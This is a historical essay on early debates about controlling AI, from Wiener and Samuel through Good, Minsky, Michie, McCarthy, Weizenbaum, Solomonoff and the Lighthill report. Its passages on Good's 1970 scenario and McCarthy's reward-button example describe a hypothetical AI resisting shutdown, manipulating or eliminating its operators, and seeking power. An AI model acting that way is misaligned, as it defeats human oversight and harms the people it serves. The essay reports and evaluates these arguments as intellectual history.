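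The warning is therefore conditional, and Wiener suggested ways to avoid the condition. He would not ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. For machine translation, he wanted an expert human translator to act as critic and teacher. He also considered an automatic check, in which one machine translates English into Danish and another translates it back. Two machines that simply copied the English would pass this test, and Wiener called it necessary but not sufficient.

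Wiener had less faith in "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding because they know that pumps can explode, but the technique is of little use against a danger that nobody has recognised. This seems right, although it applies to almost any precaution, including his handle, which only helps a driver who can see the tree.

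Wiener also tried to explain why people would give machines such power. He said some "gadget worshipers" like subordinates who never answer back, while others want to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective. He compared this avoidance to putting blank cartridges in some of a firing squad's rifles. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

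Wiener made another argument in the 1960 article that does not fit well with the monkey's paw. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined clever Greek slaves dominating their less intelligent Roman masters, and thought that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, while the paw has none in Wiener's account, and he did not explain where a machine's wishes would come from.

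### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel admitted that machines may seem to have intentions. He argued that these are either the programmer's own intentions or subsidiary ones, which the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. For example, a checkers program might keep moving towards the centre of the board, although its programmer never mentioned the centre. It would do so because the programmer told it to win and gave it a method for finding good moves, and it would stop if the programmer changed the goal or the method. On this view, machines can't rebel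 because they have no goals of their own. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This is a serious objection to the comparison with slaves, because a slave has aims that compete with his master's, whereas a program's aims, if Samuel is right, all come from the person who wrote it. Samuel also thought computers were being wrongly blamed, and in 1981 he drafted a complaint that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". A general who lets a machine start a war is surely the one at fault.

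Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will is less convincing. In the May broadcast, Turing had already said that free will might be an illusion, or that people might have it without their behaviour showing it, and that he did not know how anyone could decide. Someone who accepts that brains are machines of some kind can reject magic and still disagree with Samuel.

### The program that beat its author

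Samuel's own checkers program is a good test of his claim, and Wiener used it as his main example. As Wiener describes it, such a program scores each legal move by looking at several features of the resulting position, such as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces there are. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest score.

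Wiener mentions 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose that one move gains two points for command, and another gains two for mobility and three for pieces. With weights of 9:4:4, the first move scores 18 and the second scores 20, so the program plays the second. With 10:3:2, they score 20 and 12, so the program plays the first.

A program that doesn't learn keeps the same weights, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it every time. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, calculates which weights would have fitted the winning games better than the losing ones, and then plays with those weights. The programmer specifies how the weights change, but their values depend on the games and so partly on the opponents.

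Wiener reported in 1960 that after ten to twenty hours of play, such programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. He said they had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". In 1964 he answered the objection that the designer had built in all this intelligence. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but wrote that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

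Samuel's loss to the program proves less than Wiener suggests. A program with fixed weights might also beat its author, because it compares more moves than a person has the patience for. "Escaped" is also too strong, since the program could make only legal moves and its only goal was to win at checkers. Its endgame was clumsy, and Wiener himself recorded that Samuel, who was no expert, beat it again after some instruction and practice.

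Samuel's program shows that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean two things. The slogan is true if it means that the program had no goal except the one Samuel gave it, but false if it means that Samuel knew what the program would do. Turing had drawn the same distinction in his dispute with Hartree, and in the broadcast he added that nobody needs to understand germination before planting a seed.

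So Samuel was right about the will, at least for his own program, but this does not refute Wiener's main warning. A machine without a will can still act like the monkey's paw if it does exactly what its programmer specified, which is how Samuel said all machines behave. A checkers program can do little harm this way because the rules of checkers define winning completely. Wiener was worried about uses such as war and business, where nobody has managed to define winning.

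Samuel did not change his mind. In his 1981 comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, he accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears "largely unjustified". Samuel was probably right about the previous twenty years, when computers mostly processed information for people who could check it. That record is weak evidence about machines too fast or too complicated to check. Samuel also thought that Wiener had badly underestimated computers, and that recent advances in chips would have made Wiener even more afraid.

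### Good's intelligence explosion

Turing had said that machines would soon outstrip people, but said little about how. The British statistician I. J. Good offered a mechanism. Good is a borderline pioneer of AI because he did not found one of its main methods, though he worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war and helped build and program one of the first electronic computers. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good came to the idea after studying neural networks, and IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate an early one called the Perceptron.

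Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the statement that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His argument for what would happen next takes only a few sentences. With its unstated step added, it runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
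2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Each new machine would improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for the process to run away.
5. There would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

In 1965 it was uncertain whether people could build such a machine. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the price. This was a guess, since nobody knew how to build either machine. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would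 arrive in the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*), but none did.

Good had reason to expect that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. If people designed it, and it is far better than people at design, it should be able to improve on their work. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is harder to support. It depends on an unstated step, because a series of better and better machines need not lead to an explosion.

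Suppose the first machine scores 100 on a scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each gain after that is half the previous one, the scores go to 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reach 120. If each gain is one and a half times the previous one, the tenth successor scores about 1,233. Every machine in both series designs one better than itself, but only the second series looks like an explosion. The arithmetic is similar to that of Wiener's slow thermostat, where errors fade or grow depending on λ. Time matters too, since a successor that takes thirty years to build will not surprise anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later writer on the dangers of AI, discusses Good's paragraph as a question about the returns a machine gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

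John von Neumann had been more careful in 1949. In lectures quoted by lukeprog, he said that automata below a critical size can only build automata simpler than themselves, but that above this size the process "can become explosive" if someone arranges it properly. He was talking about complexity rather than intelligence.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that writers often leave out this condition when they quote Good.

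This condition is odd because people would need to know how to control the machine before they could trust its advice on control. A docile machine's advice may be sound, but people would need it more if the machine weren't docile, and then they would have no reason to believe it. The condition might still help if the machine is docile now and people want to keep it, or its successors, that way. Good did at least see that control was a separate problem from intelligence, and that problem wasn't solved by his argument for the intelligence explosion.

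### Good's darker view

Good had mentioned the worst outcome from the start, though he is sometimes remembered as an optimist who changed his mind. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener's readers might have replied that this aim needed to be stated more precisely. The novelist Jack Williamson had already imagined machines with an aim much like this in *With Folded Hands* (1947), where they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist.

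In a 1962 essay, Good was mainly concerned with side effects. He thought machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and that efficient robots would cause unemployment. He expected the machines to suggest political and economic remedies for these problems.

By 1970 Good was thinking about how machines might resist control. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch, but Good replied that it was "not as simple as that". The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older, well-paid men who were not afraid of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. In this story the machine need not do anything physical until people have given it the means. The story depends on the machine trying to stay switched on, so Good said that people should watch the "motivation" of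 machines, as they do with politicians.

Good wanted an association to study the question, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he suggested that people might have to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. This has the same weakness as his condition that the machine be docile, because people would have to rely on the machine's ethics while waiting for its answer.

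The clearest change came in 1998, when Good was 82 and received a Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote a short third-person autobiography for the ceremony, but nobody read it out. Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In the autobiography, Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were "lemmings".

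Barrat calls this a U-turn. It certainly reversed the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, but the danger was the same. Good had become more pessimistic about whether people would deal with it. His reason concerned governments rather than machines, and he might have held it even if he had thought the technical problem of control was easy. He gave it only briefly, in a private note, so it is difficult to know how firmly he believed it.

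### Did the new field cut itself off from Wiener?

AI researchers in the early 1960s would have found it hard to miss Wiener's warnings, even though McCarthy had wanted to avoid Wiener when he named the field. Wiener published in one of the most widely read scientific journals, Samuel answered him there within five months, and newspapers covered both men. Samuel returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), an article for social scientists, which he began by saying that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in the business magazine Fortune, with the sorcerer's apprentice, one of the fables that Wiener had used.

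The dates don't fit the theory very well either. Wiener's fullest warnings about control appeared between 1960 and 1964, some years after McCarthy chose the name. But Wiener said that *God and Golem* kept many of the ideas of his 1950 book, so the Dartmouth group could have known some of them. Their proposal raised the possibility of self-improving machines but didn't discuss how anyone would control them. This omission might be a sign that they had stopped listening to Wiener, but people applying to a foundation for money don't usually dwell on how their project could go wrong.

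The split may have had a less direct effect. Wiener explained the danger in terms of feedback, so researchers who thought feedback was the wrong way to study intelligence may have taken his warning less seriously. No statement by McCarthy or Samuel confirms this, and Samuel had an objection to Wiener that did not depend on it.

The warnings from Turing and Good are the best reason to doubt that the split mattered much. Turing spoke in 1951, before the split. Good's argument was about machine intelligence and didn't rely on cybernetics, and in 1970 he was still asking for someone to set up an association to study it. If most researchers agreed with Samuel that a machine can have no purposes except its programmer's, they had a reason to ignore Turing, Good and Wiener, whatever they thought of Wiener himself.

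## The Dartmouth founders' careers, forecasts and views of danger, 1956 to 1990

McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon led much of American AI research for three decades after the Dartmouth workshop. All four won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Minsky won it in 1969, McCarthy won it in 1971, and Newell and Simon (1976) shared the 1975 award. They often predicted what machines would achieve and by when, but said much less about whether people could control such machines.

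### Laboratories and programs

McCarthy began work on the programming language Lisp at MIT in 1958, because he wanted a program that could do calculus by textbook rules. One rule says that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so a program differentiating a sum has to run itself again on each part. Lisp allowed this, unlike the existing language Fortran. Lisp also stores data as lists. The sum *x* + 3 becomes a list that starts with a plus sign, so a program can identify it as a sum by checking the first item.

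McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that he also wrote out a Lisp function that could evaluate any Lisp expression, mostly to interest mathematicians, who paid no attention. The programmer Steve Russell saw that this function would run Lisp programs if he translated it into machine language. McCarthy was a little sceptical, but Russell did it. Lisp soon became the preferred language of AI researchers. A Lisp program is itself a list, so one program can write or alter another, as a self-improving machine would have to do.

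McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962, partly for the mild winters, and founded an AI laboratory there with money from the Defense Department's research agency. His own work followed a 1958 plan for a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and reason from them. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the plan "half-baked" at the time, according to Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012).

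A robot that reasons this way needs facts about what stays the same as well as what changes. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who later directed AI research at Edinburgh, gave the example of a robot in a world with only two places in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). When the robot lets go of an object, it can deduce from one sentence that it now holds nothing, but it needs further sentences to deduce that objects remain where they were. Michie wrote that the need for such sentences made automatic deduction unmanageable even in this toy world. McCarthy spent much of his career on this difficulty, known as the frame problem.

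Minsky stayed at MIT, where he had started an AI project with McCarthy, and founded its AI laboratory in 1970. He and his colleague Seymour Papert worked on giving machines common sense. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell a machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch.

Newell and Simon followed the Logic Theorist with the General Problem Solver. Pamela McCorduck's *Allen Newell*, in *This Could Be Important*, describes the program's "means-ends analysis", which compares the present situation with the goal and looks for a way to reduce the difference. For example, a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to be in Paris can take a plane, but planes leave from airports, so getting to the airport becomes a smaller goal, which the traveller tackles in the same way. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) records that Newell spent the rest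 of his life trying to widen such models into a general theory of the mind.

Shannon's main contribution to the subject was his work on chess. In 1950 he suggested that a program should search as many moves ahead as it could, estimate how good each resulting position was, and assume that both players would choose the best moves for themselves. Turing had the same idea independently. Ray Solomonoff continued to work on how a machine could learn to predict.

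### What they predicted

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan things like production and transport. He had prepared the address with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon told the audience that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). He then made four predictions for the next ten years. In the 1960s he and Minsky added broader ones.

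| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967–68 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967–68 | Programs had proved only minor new results. |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will write music that critics value | 1967–68 | Programs had composed music, but critics had no agreed way to judge the claim. |
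| Simon and Newell: most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | 1967–68 | Many psychologists had begun to treat thinking as information processing, but few of them wrote programs. |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | They could not. |
| Minsky, 1967: people will have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI | "Within a generation" | In 1982 Minsky called it "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". |

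American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording of the last two forecasts and reports Minsky's later admission. The chess forecast is the easiest to check. The best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess".

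Simon never apologised for the predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him about the chess forecast, he replied that he considered all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). That judgement was generous to himself, since chess took forty years instead of ten. He had a better case on psychology, where his work with Newell helped create cognitive psychology.

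The founders had seen programs do well on small problems and expected them to manage larger ones soon. They underestimated what Michie called the "natural enemy" of AI researchers, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for any search. He illustrated it with McCarthy's puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard. On a large enough board, no program can find the answer by trying arrangements. A person who notices the colours can solve it at once. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The dominoes cannot cover the board, and the same reasoning applies whatever its size. Nobody knew how to make a program notice such things for itself.

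Everyday tasks were harder still. Michie pointed out that the computer on the Apollo spacecraft could guide it to the Moon and back because engineers had written routines for every probable situation. He argued that a robot sent to the tobacconist would need far more intelligence, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and nobody could list everything else that might go wrong.

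### Minsky in Life magazine

Minsky's most famous forecast is also the least certain. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as predicting a machine with an average person's general intelligence "in from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would start to educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Other researchers told Darrach that this was too optimistic and suggested fifteen years, which also proved far too short.

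The same article contains a detailed warning about loss of control. Minsky and his colleagues expected that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one that could design a better computer, and so on. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control", Darrach quotes Minsky as saying. Good had described the same intelligence explosion, but Minsky expected it sooner. Minsky also gave a new reason why people might not be able to switch a machine off. Wiener had worried that they would not know when to do it, while Minsky thought they might depend on the machine too much. If it defended a country or ran its economy, switching it off would be like cutting off the country's food supply. It would also leave the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union, which he thought was only three years behind.

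Minsky said that people who lost control of the computers "might never get it back", and that with luck the machines might keep them as pets. He wanted researchers to solve the problem before anyone put computers in charge of systems that society depended on for its survival. He also claimed to have warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again".

Minsky later said that Life had misquoted him. Darrach was not a careful reporter. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and he says that the robot, with suitable equipment, could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. But Minsky liked to provoke people. In *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Horgan writes that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate asked him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". American Heritage attributes to Minsky a similar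 joke about pets from 1967, with a ten-year deadline. He may well have said something like the words in Life without meaning the dates as a serious estimate. The warning is more believable than the forecast, because he published a similar warning under his own name in 1984.

### Michie's meeting and poll

In June 1972 Michie brought ten people, including McCarthy, to the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for the Dartmouth workshop, provided the villa. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from the foundation's archives. The papers Michie chose included Good's on the ultraintelligent machine but not Wiener's 1960 article, though both dealt with much the same danger.

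The group listed several risks. People might lose control because they could not understand complex systems, or lose freedom by handing decisions to machines. Political "megalomaniacs" might use the technology, and countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it. In his 1973 article, Michie described a more specific case, in which city dwellers depend on computer networks that run their telephones, sewage, traffic and police, and that people no longer fully understand. He suggested auditing programs and building other programs to explain them. But the group did not call for action in its joint conclusion, because it thought machine intelligence had to develop further first.

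Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He also gave it to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field, and published the results in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered considered the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in AI to enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

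The respondents also disagreed about when machines would match human intelligence. According to AI Impacts (2015), roughly a third expected it in 20 years, another third in 50, and the rest later. The first group was wrong, and the second group's date, 2022, was early but not absurd.

The poll does not show what AI researchers in general believed. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67, how many answered the takeover question, or what he meant by "substantial". A respondent could have meant one chance in ten over two centuries, or an even chance within a lifetime. But the poll does show that a researcher in 1972 could take the idea seriously without being eccentric. If so many of the people Michie asked thought the risk was real, they did strikingly little about it. Michie tried to arrange further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants.

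McCarthy told the group that it was "too early to speculate". Powell considers this disingenuous, because the participants speculated freely about benefits and had good reason to protect their funding. That may be true of the group, but McCarthy also had an argument. He expected researchers to work out what intelligence is before programming it, so they would understand the AI they built. He thought they could also ask the machine what each policy would lead to. He saw no reason for a machine to want freedom or power unless somebody deliberately gave it those desires.

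McCarthy made an exception for systems that improved themselves in ways people did not understand, which he thought could be dangerous without precautions. If a machine's task was to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. The machine could then seek power without anyone having programmed it to, because power would help it get the button pressed. McCarthy thought attempts to build such systems were still too primitive to do any harm. But the neural networks that now dominate the field are closer to these systems than to the kind he expected.

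### Weizenbaum against McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by reusing the user's own words in its replies. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might get the reply "How long have you been unhappy?", because the program had found "I am" and copied the rest of the sentence. People still asked for private conversations with it, and some therapists suggested using such programs for treatment. These reactions shocked Weizenbaum, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was partly a response to them.

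In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. He argued that its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters, because it would not have grown up as a person does, and that people should not give it some tasks even if it could do them.

Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. He thought a surgeon has to see a patient partly as an object to cut into flesh, but should not forget that the patient is a person. Patients, however, should never have to see themselves as mere objects. Weizenbaum feared that treatment by a machine would teach them to do so, and would spread an impoverished idea of what a human being is. He compared such treatment to a lobotomy, which may also remove the symptoms.

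He also complained more broadly about people who reason only about means. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Each step was a reasonable answer to the question of how to replace the bombing, and nobody had to ask whether the aim itself was right.

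In the spring of 1976, McCarthy circulated a hostile draft review of Weizenbaum's book. It linked the book to the "new left" and to quarrels over academic appointments at MIT, which Weizenbaum called "simply indecent". McCarthy also wrongly took Weizenbaum to be claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. These were the weakest parts of the review, and McCarthy agreed to drop or reword some of them in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976).

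McCarthy made a stronger argument when he asked for a rule. Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", including work towards computer psychotherapy, and McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He feared that, without a definition, such words would help people who wanted the power to stop research they disliked. He also thought that Weizenbaum blamed rationality for errors that came from bad assumptions. If a program gives a wrong answer because someone put false assumptions into it, he argued, the remedy is to correct the assumptions. He suggested the usual medical precautions for computer psychotherapy, which were to test whether it works and what side effects it has.

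Those tests could show whether patients feel better, but they would not settle the dispute, because Weizenbaum was worried about how a whole culture would come to think of people. McCarthy's reply about alien intelligence was weaker. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. But they still have human bodies and families, which a computer does not.

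Weizenbaum's main fear was that people would willingly hand over things they ought to keep, not that they would lose control of machines. He did also say that computer systems were growing beyond human understanding, as the column *Good Data Going Bad* reports. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* compares ELIZA's users to OpenAI's head of safety, who described an emotional conversation with ChatGPT in 2023. People can hand such things over to machines that are not very intelligent, so this danger was more immediate in 1976 than any discussed at Lake Como.

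### Minsky's genie

In an October 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, Minsky wrote that he expected programming as people knew it to disappear (Minsky 1984). Instead of writing out every step, people would express what they wanted through words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Many people now program in roughly this way, which Minsky thought would bring serious risks.

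Minsky warned that a user who lets a servant, human or mechanical, choose the means may discover too late that the servant has misunderstood the goal. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more ways this can happen. Minsky cited "The Monkey's Paw" and the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had twenty years before, but did not mention Wiener.

Minsky also doubted that people have one clear purpose, whereas Wiener wrote as though they have one and fail to put it into the machine correctly. A mind contains many conflicting wishes, Minsky thought, so people deceive themselves when they say that they know what they want but can't quite express it. For example, someone who asks a machine to reduce his workload may also want to feel needed at the office. A more precise instruction will not help him until he has decided which matters more.

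Minsky thought the "ultimate risk" would come when people built goal-seeking programs that could increase their own powers. People would be tempted to build them partly to avoid the effort of working out what they wanted. He suggested that someone given three wishes would first ask the genie to tell them what they wanted most. If machines were that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

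This partly answers Samuel, who had said that all of a machine's goals come from its programmer. Minsky could agree with him and still expect trouble, because a programmer can put in a goal by mistake. But he gave no argument for his claim that the slightest accident would be enough. All his examples of machines with harmful goals came from fiction, including HAL from *2001* and the robots of *With Folded Hands*.

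Of the four men who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, only Minsky clearly warned in public about loss of control. McCarthy described a way it could happen, but considered it unlikely and expected adequate safeguards. Shannon told the magazine *Omni* in 1987 that he could imagine people one day being to robots what dogs are to people, and that he was rooting for the machines. This was much like Minsky's idea that machines might keep people as pets, but Shannon did not mean it as a warning. Rochester left no known warning.

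### Solomonoff's arithmetic

Solomonoff was not one of the four, but he gave more thought than they did to how fast AI might advance. His *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) set out milestones from a general theory of problem solving, through a machine with roughly human ability in several fields, to machines with many times the capacity of all computer scientists together. He thought the theory might take one to fifty years. Newell and Simon had earlier tried and failed to get the General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, which gave little reason to shorten that estimate.

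His argument for what would follow is a short piece of mathematics. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of equal ability, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *R* the rate of spending on machines. Then:

- d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*, which means that the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing is cheaper.
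- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*, which means that a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate.

Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, the rate in 1985. A community twice as large would halve it every two years. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*. The community's growth rate therefore rises roughly with the square of its size, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. This takes about eleven years if the yearly budget would buy a tenth of the original community's capacity at the starting price. It takes a little over twenty-one years with a budget ten times smaller, so spending less delays the result but does not prevent it.

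Good had left out the step from better machines to an explosion. Solomonoff's equations include one by assuming that each halving of cost is no harder than the last. If each halving needs much more research than the one before, growth can slow down. Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations are no longer valid, and he settled for a hundredfold increase over the eleven years. He guessed that hardware equal to ten thousand human brains would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million about forty years later. On these figures, the eleven years would begin around 2025 if the software existed by then.

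He worried about what he called "future shock". The previous hundred years had produced relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, any of which might take a person years to understand. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He thought people had used nuclear energy badly even though they had had decades to decide what to do with it.

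Solomonoff thought the machines themselves could help. They could explain each new technology, and he thought people would be foolish to use one that the machines could not make understandable. They could also predict how a policy would affect society. But he noticed that publishing a prediction can make it come true. If a machine announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas a reassuring announcement might have saved the bank. Either prediction would be correct if published, so the machine would be deciding whether the bank survived. Solomonoff proposed giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for such cases, or letting a human intermediary choose which prediction to publish. He did not discuss what people should do if the guidelines turned out to be wrong.

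## Why researchers dropped the name and how it came back, 1973 to 2016

Early in 1973, at about the time Michie published his poll on machine takeover, Britain's Science Research Council released a report that questioned whether artificial intelligence was a single field at all. The council was the main funder of university science, and AI researchers were asking it for more money, including for an expensive American computer for Edinburgh. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, had wanted an outsider's view and had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, to write the report.

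Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that Lighthill spent 39 working days on his report and charged £491.40. It also found that the council had given him a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it looked. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council specifically wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

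### Lighthill's case against a single field

Lighthill sorted AI research by purpose in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also includes comments by four other scientists. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Between them he put category B, "Building Robots". He used "robot" loosely, for any device or program that imitated human abilities without taking over a useful job. A program that stacked imaginary blocks on an imaginary table counted as a robot.

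Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had achieved something, though less than hoped, and deserved support. But an engineer automating a factory has little in common with a biologist modelling the visual cortex. The case for one field called AI therefore depended on the robot builders, who were supposed to supply ideas to both sides, and he judged that they had failed. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years.

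Lighthill mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, as Michie did, and pointed out that it gets worse as a program has more facts to combine. He concluded that programs worked only when people had put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He also criticized the field for its founders' failed forecasts, and noted that respected scientists were still writing to him about machines that might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

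Lighthill praised one program, SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd had written at MIT. It discussed its table of blocks in ordinary English and carried out orders. Lighthill doubted, correctly, that the method would extend to a larger world, because a large computer could only just manage slow conversation about blocks. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even with its own blocks.

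### The replies and the television debate

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour that would apply to both brains and machines. Michie made the same point by comparing robots to wind tunnels. Both are equipment for testing ideas, and nobody would call a wind tunnel the link between aircraft and birds, because that link is aerodynamics. But Michie admitted that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive, and Lighthill doubted that it would ever arrive.

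Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label to attach to a very mixed bunch of activities" and thought that the sooner people forgot it, the better. He complained that the term was too vague for anyone to have a sensible policy for or against it, but he did not want the council to stop all the work.

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a former chemist who worked alongside Michie at Edinburgh, also sided with Lighthill. He valued AI for what it could reveal about human thought, and proposed the name "cognitive science" in his comment. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), he was more comfortable with the title of cognitive scientist for the rest of his career.

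In June 1973 Lighthill defended his conclusions in *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, a BBC television debate at the Royal Institution in London. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed him. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), include the question "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Geneticists study fruit flies because they are small and breed quickly, and McCarthy thought chess served AI in the same way. Lighthill had speculated that men build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. McCarthy wrote that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist review AI.

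McCarthy answered Lighthill more carefully in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineers had built an automatic landing system for aircraft with less than one failure in ten million landings. McCarthy replied that such a system has radio signals to guide it and a cleared runway. To land on an unmarked dirt strip, a machine would have to find the strip, tell it from a road and notice any cows on it. He thought this would need AI, which was not nearly ready.

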